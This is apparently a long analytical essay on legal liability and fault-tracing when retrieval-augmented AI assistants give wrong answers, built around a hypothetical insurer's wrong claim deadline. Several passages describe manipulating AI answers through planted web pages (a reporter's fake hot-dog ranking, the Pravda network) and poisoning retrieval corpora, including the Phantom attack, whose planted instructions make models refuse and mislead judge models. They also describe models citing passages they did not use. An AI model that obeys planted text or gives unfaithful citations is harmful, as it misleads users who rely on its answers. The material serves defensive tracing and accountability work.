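In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the EU's old product liability directive, the Court of Justice of the EU held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. An American appeals court had reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous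 ones and needed liver transplants. That court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It thought software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

Suppose a website wrongly tells people they can switch the electricity back on in a flooded kitchen as soon as the floor looks dry. The website's author has published information and is not a manufacturer under the Directive, although national negligence law may still apply. The insurer's assistant is software and therefore a product, but the insurer can argue that the software worked correctly and only the content was wrong, as in the newspaper case. That argument is much weaker if the assistant generates the false advice itself, because the error then comes from the software's operation.

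The injured woman could reply that answering questions safely is the assistant's whole purpose, whereas a newspaper is only paper that carries advice. She seems right insofar as the insurer could have designed the assistant to refuse such questions or to give standard safety advice. The search supplier can also rely on the recital, but only partly, because the Directive treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a service that can be defective, even though traffic data are information. The new rules are so recent that no court has yet decided how the recital fits with that treatment.

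### How often the source is at fault

The most widely reported figures on Google's AI Overviews come from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi entered questions into Google from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and collected the passages the overview cited. GPT-5 judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited passages supported every claim.

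Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in early 2026, 91% answered the question correctly, but 57% of those correct answers contained at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. Only 39% of all the assessed overviews were both correct and fully supported.

The better-known figure of 56% comes from a much smaller comparison. Oumi had 158 questions for which it could assess overviews from both late 2025 and early 2026, before and after Google changed the underlying model. Overviews that were correct but included an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all 158. The New York Times, which had asked for the study, gives these figures as shares of the correct answers in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, published in the Miami Herald, but among correct answers alone the rise was from about 42% to 60%.

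Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have read text beyond the cited passages. An "unsupported" claim in this study could therefore be true, and could have come from a page Google didn't list.

Two errors from the study had different origins. The first was at least partly in the source. For a question about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987. The museum opened in 1986, but a linked Wikipedia page gave both years. The second error was entirely Google's. For a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview stated that there was no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's own list, which included him.

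Two newer studies checked far more claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. This total includes 7.0% that no cited page mentioned, 2.7% that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4% on which the sources disagreed with each other. The team could not read social media pages, which may have supported some of these claims, so the true rate could be as low as 5.3%.

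*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI overviews against criteria written by physicians. The team estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that instruction wasn't on any of the cited pages.

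| | Questions | Correctness | Claims that cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | 91% of overviews answered correctly | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Not tested | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | 22.2% made a harmful or inaccurate claim, where physicians had named one to avoid | 57% |

Subject alone doesn't explain the gap between the last two, because Xu and colleagues found 95% support for health claims. But they had only 74 health overviews, mostly from short searches, while Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words. The studies also used different AI models as checkers, and the health study's checker was stricter than human readers.

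None of the three studies measured how many false answers came from false pages. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as consistent if a cited page supported it, so an overview that repeated the broker's 90 days would have counted as consistent. In Webb's data, cited passages supported about half of the claims in the incorrect overviews, but those claims may have been true statements surrounding a wrong answer. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. The team suggests that the model may answer largely from its training, or write first and look for citations afterwards, but could not test either explanation. A court therefore cannot presume that a false answer was invented or that it came from a source, and has to look at the passages in each case.

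### The hot dog championship

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how easily a single page could change an AI answer. He published an article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his own little-read website and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Gizmodo reports that Google's Gemini repeated it too.

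Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew of the problem and were working on it. But when his interviewer searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police, the subject of another article he had made up, an AI Overview still described the fictional officers by name. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take his title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks his version won because several other pages had mentioned it by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

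In May 2026 Google updated its spam policy to include attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the company said the change only clarified rules it already enforced. Sites that break the policy can fall in the rankings or disappear from them.

Germain deserves more of the blame for his page than a broker who makes an honest mistake, because he wrote it to mislead. But his experiment also makes it harder for search suppliers to claim they couldn't have foreseen the problem, since a company that has changed its policy to deal with planted pages can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. This matters most when the author has something to sell. Germain found, for example, AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

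### The Pravda network

The second, much larger case is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of cases and were inconclusive in the rest.

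In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. The team therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

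The two results are compatible if NewsGuard asked mainly about stories that only Pravda had covered, since a high rate would then be expected. The low rate is better evidence about ordinary use, though 13 questions are very few. Data voids also make it harder to blame the supplier for its ranking, since it had no better page to offer. The supplier could still have returned nothing, and the generator could have warned that it had found only one source.

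Companies responded with mixed success. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, but The Decoder reports that it then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. The French company Mistral's chatbot kept repeating false claims at the same rate, about 37%. Anthropic's Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers in May 2025 without citing Pravda. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time. The questions differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable. In the July 2026 test, chatbots on average debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and left false claims unchallenged more often than ordinary lists of links did. Microsoft's search engine no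 longer produces a summary for the questions its summaries had failed on.

An author who could answer for these claims is often hard to find. According to DW, the French agency Viginum found that the sites publish no original articles and copy from social media accounts, Russian news agencies and official websites. Six of ten chatbots repeated one of the network's fabricated claims about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Grosu could probably not enforce a judgment against a website in Moscow, so a rule that let him sue only the source would leave him with no practical remedy.

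### The flooded kitchen with a false source and with an invented answer

In both versions of the insurer's case, the customer sees the same sentence and loses the same payment. In the first, the broker's page gives 90 days, the search service returns that page, and the generator repeats the figure. In the second, the search service returns only the insurer's current booklet, which gives 30 days, but the generator still writes 90.

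| View | False source | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever gives the answer is responsible | The insurer | The insurer |
| An answer is a search result | The broker; the insurer only after a complaint | The insurer, since nobody else made the claim |
| Suppliers answer for their parts | The search company, but only if its service was at fault, for example because it kept a page that the broker had corrected | Not the search company, which returned the right text |
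| Developers should build models that weigh sources | The developer, if the model had reason to doubt the page | The developer |

Only the first view lets the customer ignore the difference. In the Air Canada case, Jake Moffatt won even though the tribunal never established why the chatbot was wrong.

The search-result view changes the most, and it has a weakness that doesn't appear in defamation cases. A blogger who makes a false accusation is liable to the victim, but a broker who publishes a wrong deadline usually owes nothing to strangers who lose money by relying on it. The customer has no contract with the broker, and under section 675 of the German Civil Code, advice alone does not make the adviser liable. American courts generally limit such claims to people the adviser meant to guide. The customer could therefore blame the broker but would have no one to recover her losses from.

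Under the view about model developers, the developer's defence is strongest in the first version if the model did not also receive the booklet. Even then, the model could have detected that a broker was describing another company's policy.

The insurer is also better able than Google to catch the error. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) conclude from a theoretical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to check the system. Software that compares each answer with the retrieved passages would catch the invented 90-day deadline but miss the one copied from the broker. The insurer can catch both by comparing every deadline with its own policies. Google has no document of its own to check for the opening date of a museum in Jamaica. Having accurately copied a false page is therefore a much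 weaker excuse for a company answering questions about its own business than for one answering questions about everyone else's.

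## Whether a wrong answer can be traced to the part that caused it

The generator may have copied the 90-day deadline from a broker's page or made it up. The difference matters most when the insurer asks a supplier to share the loss. To find out which happened, an investigator has to rebuild the answer from records and then change one part at a time.

### What a retrieval log has to contain

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
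|---|---|
| The query as the retriever received it, and the time | Whether automatic rewriting changed the customer's question |
| Versions of the retriever and embedding model, and settings such as *k* | Whether an update or a setting changed the ranking |
| Version of the index | Which documents the retriever could have found that day |
| An identifier and a hash for each passage | Whether the text has changed since |
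| Ranks and scores, including those of passages that just missed the cut | Whether the 30-day clause ranked eleventh or was missing |
| The full text that the generator received | Whether it included the clause, and under what instruction |
| Version and settings of the generator | Whether the insurer can still run the same model |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. It lets the insurer show that a booklet in its archive is the one the retriever found, without copying the booklet into every log entry. But nobody can recover a text from its hash, so the insurer also needs the archive.

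A company with its own corpus needs little storage to keep old indexes. A vector of 3,072 numbers takes up about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so the vectors for 20,000 passages take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. The insurer can save one copy whenever the index changes and record only the version number in the log.

These records are enough to trace some faults without an experiment. If the index held no 30-day clause on the day of the question, the insurer had left it out. If the clause was in the index but ranked below the top *k*, the error arose in retrieval. If the generator received the clause and still wrote 90, the problem lies in the generator, its instructions or another passage.

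An insurer that rents live web search can fill in only part of the table. It doesn't know which version of the index or the ranking the search company was using, and it can't go back to either. If it repeats the query a month later, the web will have changed. It can keep the links, but the pages behind them may have changed too, and a public web archive may hold a copy from another day or none at all. Microsoft does not give developers the text its search returned, so they can't even compute a hash of it. An insurer whose supplier reveals the passages can at best repeat the last step, by giving the same passages to the same generator.

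Even that step may give a different result when repeated, because a generator can produce different answers to identical input. An investigator should therefore repeat the step many times and count how often "90 days" appears.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not mention retrieved passages or index versions. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the log must include the database that the system searched and the input that led to a match, which is close to what a retrieval log should record. Like Article 25, these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and would probably not cover the insurer's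 assistant. The insurer will therefore mostly decide for itself whether to keep a retrieval log.

### Checking each part against its own inputs

Many assistants now pass text through several models before anyone reads it. One model plans the search, others read pages and write notes, and a main one, often called the orchestrator, writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three such systems by comparing what each model wrote with what it had received. If a claim in the final report has no support in the orchestrator's inputs, the error began there. Otherwise, they check the model that supplied that support. To trace errors this way, developers need a log of the inputs and outputs of every step, not just the first search and the final answer.

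In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the model that wrote research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences and the orchestrator made them in 30.9%, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. A final report does not use everything in the notes, so a part can make many mistakes that readers never see. A supplier's general error rate is therefore poor evidence that its part caused a particular wrong answer.

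About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims without support. The rest were problems with citations, such as a true statement with no source beside it, and would seldom cost a customer money. The team had people check a sample of 50 sentences, and the tracing matched their judgments on 75% of the relevant ones. That level of agreement is useful to a developer deciding which part to improve, but a court would want better evidence before making one company pay another.

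The method assumes that whatever a model receives is true. If the broker's page gives 90 days and every model repeats it accurately, the method finds no error. It also tests only whether the inputs support a sentence, and a generator can write a supported sentence without using its inputs.

### Removing passages

A more direct way to look for a cause is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a tool that does this systematically. It divides the retrieved text into sentences and removes random selections of them. Each time, it computes the probability *p* that the model would still write the original answer. It then looks for weights that fit the results:

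$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v* is 1 if a sentence stayed in and 0 if the tool removed it, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w* is the sentence's score. The left side maps probabilities from between 0 and 1 onto the whole range of numbers, so that a simple sum can fit them. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the effect.

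Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that causes a statement from text that supports it. Suppose the generator misreads "30 days for home claims, 90 days for travel claims" and tells the flooded customer she has 90 days. A search for supporting text finds nothing, because no passage gives 90 days for home claims. The removal test points to the misread sentence. If removing text barely changes the answer, the answer probably came from the model's training.

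The simplest version of the test, which removes one passage at a time, fails when either of two passages would have been enough to produce the answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two texts that give the same release date for a television series. In the insurer's case, the two might be the withdrawn booklet and the broker's page. Suppose, with invented figures, that the generator writes "90 days" 5% of the time with neither text, 90% of the time with either one, and 92% of the time with both. Removing either one lowers the figure by only two points, so the test would attribute little of the answer to either text, although together they raised the figure by 87 points.

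The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, deals with this by adding the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. In the example, whichever text comes first adds 85 points and the other adds 2, so each receives 43.5. For *n* passages, the value of passage *T* is

$$\phi(T)=\sum_{R}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R\cup\{T\})-v(R)\big]$$

where *R* runs over every set of other passages, |*R*| is the number of passages in it, and *v*(*R*) is the probability of the answer when the generator sees only those passages. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the passages in *R* come before *T*.

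The exact calculation soon takes a lot of computing, because ten passages can form 1,024 different sets and 20 can form more than a million. TracLLM reduces the work by scoring groups of passages, discarding the groups that matter least and splitting the rest. In a test on one set of questions, it found 89% of the texts planted by a well-known attack. However, *AttnTrace* (2025), which proposes a faster method, reports that TracLLM still needs hundreds of seconds per answer. An insurer could easily wait that long for one disputed claim, but not before every reply.

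### RAGForensics and RAGOrigin

Removal tests examine only the passages that the generator received. After an attack, a deployer also wants to find harmful texts that ranked just below them, since these could mislead the next customer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called RAGForensics. Given a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, it retrieves the top *k* texts and prompts a language model to flag any that led to that answer. It then removes the flagged texts and retrieves again until it has *k* texts that the model has not flagged.

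Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, then developed RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* The method works in three steps and does not need access to the internals of the retriever or the generator.

To narrow the search, RAGOrigin first ranks the whole corpus by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of *k* texts. It gives each block in turn to the generator, and a second language model judges whether the new answer matches the wrong one. It stops once only half of the blocks so far have produced the wrong answer. For example, if *k* is 5 and the first block produces "90 days" but the second does not, the tool stops and examines those 10 texts. If the first two blocks produce it and the next two do not, it examines 20.

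The second step gives each of these texts three scores. The first is the similarity between the text's vector and the question's. The second, also a measure of relevance, is how likely the question's words are to follow the text, according to a small open model. The third is how likely the wrong answer is to follow the text and the question, according to the same model. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the texts under examination, and takes their mean. With invented figures, the withdrawn booklet might score 1.0, 0.8 and 1.5, for a mean of 1.1. The current booklet is about as relevant but makes the wrong answer, "90 days", unlikely, so it might score 0.9, 0.8 and −1.4, for a mean of 0.1.

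In the last step, RAGOrigin uses *k*-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the texts into two groups by their mean scores. It treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so the deployer doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted.

The team tested the tool on seven datasets and 15 attacks. In the main experiments, with nine attacks on five datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. The attacks succeeded on 69% to 100% of the target questions before the team deleted the flagged texts, and on at most 1% afterward. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

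RAGForensics did nearly as well against attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer. But on two datasets it missed 79% and 87% of the texts planted by Phantom, an attack that the RAGOrigin team used to make the system refuse to answer. Those texts contained instructions that also misled the model judging them. ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of the planted texts on one dataset, although in its own tests it had ranked hidden instructions first more than 95% of the time. This may be partly because the RAGOrigin team planted five texts for every question. Each could produce the wrong answer on its own, so removing one would often have changed little.

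RAGOrigin's accuracy also stayed at 98% or higher when ten relevant texts per question were added between the wrong answer and the investigation. This is encouraging for an insurer whose corpus keeps growing, but RAGOrigin can't trace an answer to the old booklet if the insurer has already deleted it and nobody kept a copy.

RAGOrigin can mistake a document left in by accident for one planted by an attacker. The withdrawn booklet is close to the question and makes "90 days" a likely answer, and the tool uses these same properties to identify planted texts. Its clustering step also always produces a higher-scoring group, even if nobody has planted anything. To catch the generator's own errors, the researchers first ask it the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the generator, and this correctly identified 97% of the errors that had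 arisen without an attack. But this check would not catch an error caused by an outdated booklet, and the booklet would then appear in the group that the tool labels poisoned. A person has to find out whether an attacker planted the text or a colleague forgot to remove it.

RAGOrigin assumes that nobody has attacked the retriever, which is its most important limit in disputes with suppliers. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that many systems use closed retrievers, which outsiders cannot easily alter. That argument does not cover tampering by a supplier's employee, or an embedding model that a deployer downloaded from a public site. RAGOrigin uses the deployer's own retriever both to rank the corpus and to compute one of its three scores. If someone had altered that retriever to put the withdrawn booklet first whenever a customer asked about deadlines, RAGOrigin would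 flag the booklet. The insurer would then blame its own staff for leaving an old document in the corpus and keep using the altered retriever. Running the same question through an untampered copy or a different retriever could reveal the problem, though two good retrievers often return different documents even when neither has been altered.

The tool also relies on honest users. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get a good document removed. For example, a broker might gain from persuading an insurer to delete the page that contradicts the broker's own. The team therefore recommends that a person check each case.

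### Citations and causes

The assistant may cite the broker's page after "90 days" even if the figure came from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training, then look for a passage that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the passage did not contribute to the answer. The model might even cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

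Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a few copied words can change which passage a model cites. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and required it to cite one passage after every sentence of its answer. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of those sentences, pasted them at the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article was still among the five passages.

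The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set with web pages. An insurer's assistant might therefore answer from memory but cite a travel insurance help page because it contains the words "90 days to file a claim". The customer would then complain about a page the assistant hadn't used to produce her answer.

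These rates are lower than the up to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported from a similar test, but the two are hard to compare because the earlier study used a much larger model and did not check how often it would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan's results show how much this check can matter. When they planted words in passages that their model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it cited them every time.

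They acknowledge that their results allow a more charitable interpretation. The altered passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this was the case. Even on this interpretation, a reader can learn from the citation only where the words appear.

Better answers do not necessarily come with more faithful citations. The study included three search models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources measurably more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

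*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem. If a model says "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris, its answer doesn't show whether it used the passage. The team therefore kept only questions for which they knew the model's answer without a passage, then showed it a passage with a different answer, such as Rome. If the model switched to Rome, it had followed the passage.

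On a dataset called ConflictQA, Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage on 94.2% of 779 questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 93.4% of 617. These rates do not hold everywhere. On another dataset, NQSwap, Llama followed the passage on only 75 of 120 questions, kept its own answer on 37 and gave neither answer on 8. When the text contained evidence for both answers, it kept its own answer about 65% of the time and chose the new one only 7% of the time. An insurer that leaves two contradictory booklets in its corpus may therefore get the generator's prior belief instead of either booklet's authority. Both models are small by present standards, so an investigator should test the generator that the insurer actually used. (Whether developers can train a model to choose better between conflicting passages is a separate matter.)

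When a retrieved passage agrees with what the generator learned in training, it can be hard to tell which one an answer came from. Suppose the generator learned that insurers commonly allow 90 days, and the broker's page wrongly gives the customer's deadline as 90 days too. An investigator can run two tests on the saved input. If she removes the page, the generator still writes "90 days", so the customer would have received the wrong deadline without it. If she changes the page to 60 days, the generator writes "60 days", so a correct page might have prevented the error. Both tests are accurate, and the broker can rely on the first while the model developer relies on the second.

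### Swapping the retriever and the generator

Tests on passages cannot show whether a new retriever or a new generator caused a rise in errors. To find out, an insurer can swap the parts. Suppose it replaced both in one weekend, and wrong answers rose from 4% to 20%. It still has the old parts, so it puts the same questions to all four combinations of old and new retrievers and generators. The following results are invented.

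| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 4% wrong | 6% wrong |
| New retriever | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |

The new retriever alone adds 6 points and the new generator alone adds 2, so the other 8 of the 16 points appear only when the insurer uses both. This could happen if the new retriever returned outdated passages more often and the new generator relied on whichever passage came first. The old generator would have detected many of the contradictions, and the old retriever would have produced fewer.

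Each supplier can now choose a favourable figure. The retriever's supplier can truthfully claim that its part adds only 6 points to the old system, and the generator's developer can claim only 2. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over both orders:

| | Retriever adds | Generator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever changed first | 10 − 4 = 6 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Generator changed first | 20 − 6 = 14 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
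| Average | 10 | 6 |

The two averages add up to the full 16 points. The method needs all four combinations, and an insurer may not be able to run them all. If the supplier has retired the old embedding model, the insurer may know the original 4% from its records, but it cannot test the old retriever with the new generator. It then has only the first row, in which the generator looks worse than the retriever, although the retriever looks worse when both orders are averaged.

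The insurer also needs enough questions. With a separate random sample of 100 questions for each combination, the standard error of the 8-point joint effect would be about 6 points, so the effect could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be about 2 points. Asking every combination the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise.

The retriever's supplier should not automatically pay ten sixteenths of the losses and the generator's developer six. The formula splits the joint effect equally only because it treats the two parts alike, and their makers may have had very different duties. The retriever's supplier may have promised an error rate of no more than 12% with the old generator, and kept that promise. The developer may have warned that the new generator favours the first passage it reads. Only the insurer decided to combine the two,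 and it could have run this test before launch. On those facts, it has a weak claim against either company for the 8 joint points. Its claim against the retriever's supplier would be much stronger if the supplier had advertised its product as compatible with the new generator.

The calculation also leaves out anyone whose contribution stayed the same. If the withdrawn booklet was in the corpus throughout, the calculation assigns none of the 16 points to the insurer's failure to remove it, even though deleting it might have lowered all four error rates.

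Averages don't settle an individual claim either. The old system may also have answered the flooded customer's question wrongly. The insurer can put her question to all four combinations, several times each, and may find that only the two new parts together produce "90 days". In that case, keeping either old part would have saved her claim. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular cause, and by that test each new part is a cause of her whole loss, whatever its average share. If either new part alone would have produced the error, neither part counts as a cause under that test, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats both as causes. In both situations, a court still has to decide which company had a duty to prevent the error.

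## Whether a retriever can be tested before it is swapped in

An insurer that tests a new retriever before swapping it in can avoid some errors it would otherwise have to trace afterwards. If a fault gets past every reasonable test, the insurer also has a stronger claim against its supplier.

### Recall, nDCG and the labels behind them

Suppliers usually advertise a retriever with its scores on a standard test, which consists of a fixed collection of documents, a list of questions, and labels marking which documents are relevant to each question. Recall at *k* is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first *k* results. Suppose the 30-day clause and a definition of when the 30 days begin are the only passages relevant to the flooded customer's question. If the retriever ranks the clause second and the definition fourth, recall at 3 is 1/2 and recall at 5 is 2/2.

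Recall ignores the order of the first *k* results. Another common score, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit for relevant documents near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k},\qquad \text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *r* is 1 if the result at rank *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. In the example, DCG at 5 is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂5 = 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. The best order would put the two passages first and second, giving a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG at 5 is 1.06/1.63 = 0.65.

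Neither score depends on whether a document is true. If the labeler marked the withdrawn booklet as relevant because it discusses filing deadlines, a retriever that ranks it first gets full credit. The scores don't measure safety either, since instructions for staging a burglary are highly relevant to a question about how to stage one.

The choice of which documents count as relevant can also hide a bias in the retriever. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding models with the keyword method BM25 at finding the source files that a programmer had to change. On one set of questions, the main embedding model led by 0.034 in nDCG at 10, a score for how well the top ten results are ranked. The lead grew to 0.165 when test files (files that check whether the code works) also counted as relevant if the programmer had edited them, although neither ranking had changed.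 Embedding models put a test file first for 59% of these questions, and BM25 did so for 34%. An insurer could have a similar problem if its new retriever ranked short help pages above the policy terms. The help pages may leave out the exceptions, and a score that counts both as relevant would not reveal the change.

### The same agents with two retrievers

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the retriever matters to agents, which are models that decide what to search for and how often. They began with 1,266 existing questions that usually take many searches to answer. Because live web search changes from day to day, they replaced it with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI's model o3 looked for pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages were sufficient. The final set has 830 questions,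 with an average of about 6 supporting documents and 76 misleading ones each.

The team ran each agent once with BM25 and once with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Every search returned the beginnings of five documents. The models were current in August 2025.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings | Gain in points | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 10 |
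| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 | 7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 23 |

Nobody could have predicted these gains from the retrieval scores. With each whole question as the search query, recall at 5 was 1.2% for BM25 and 14.5% for the embedding model. This same twelvefold difference corresponded to a gain of 10 points of accuracy for one agent and 21 for another. GPT-5 made up for much of BM25's weakness by searching repeatedly, eventually finding 62% of the supporting documents. An assistant that searches only once per question cannot compensate this way.

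Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at once, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its errors with either retriever therefore happened because it had not found the right documents.

The size of the collection matters too. Chen and colleagues enlarged theirs to about 9.8 million documents and tested two open models on it. With Qwen3-32B, the embedding model's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They correctly conclude that the larger collection did not change which retriever was better, but an insurer deciding whether a better retriever is worth its price needs to know how much better it is on a corpus like the insurer's.

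### Agents that need less help from the retriever

Scores on these 830 questions have risen a good deal since then. In March, LightOn (2026), a company that develops retrievers, reported 87.6% with a small model of its own. In May, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) reported 83.1% with GPT-5.5 and plain BM25. In November, *CORE* (2026) reported new best results with a system that searches coarsely and then finely.

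Hsu and colleagues' work suggests that a good agent can manage with a simple retriever. Using GPT-5 and BM25, they raised accuracy from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% that GPT-5 had reached with embeddings. They adjusted BM25 for long documents, fetched up to 1,000 results per search, and gave the agent separate tools for paging through the results and opening documents. (The 58.3% comes from the same answers that Chen and colleagues had scored at 55.9%. A different model judged them. On the benchmark's leaderboard, which Tevatron hosts, they score 57.6%.)

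The agent still depended heavily on how the retriever was set up. BM25 has two settings, one for how much a repeated word adds to a document's score and one for how strongly length counts against it. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 64% correctly with the default settings and 82% with better ones. Hsu and colleagues chose the better settings using questions from the same benchmark, which probably raised the second score a little. Even so, a supplier that changed these two settings in a hosted index might affect its customers' answers as much as a new retriever would.

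Longer result lists helped the agent less than their recall suggests. With 1,000 results per search, the lists contained 95.8% of the supporting documents, but the agent looked at excerpts from at most about 75% of those documents, whatever the list length.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, replaced the retriever with ordinary terminal commands such as grep, which finds exact strings in files. Their agent used these commands to search the documents, then read the text around each match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever and 80.0% with the commands, while the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The team also changed the software that ran the agent, so the commands may not account for the whole gain. In 142 of the 176 questions that only the new system got right, the old one had found at least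 one document containing the answer but had not made good use of what it found.

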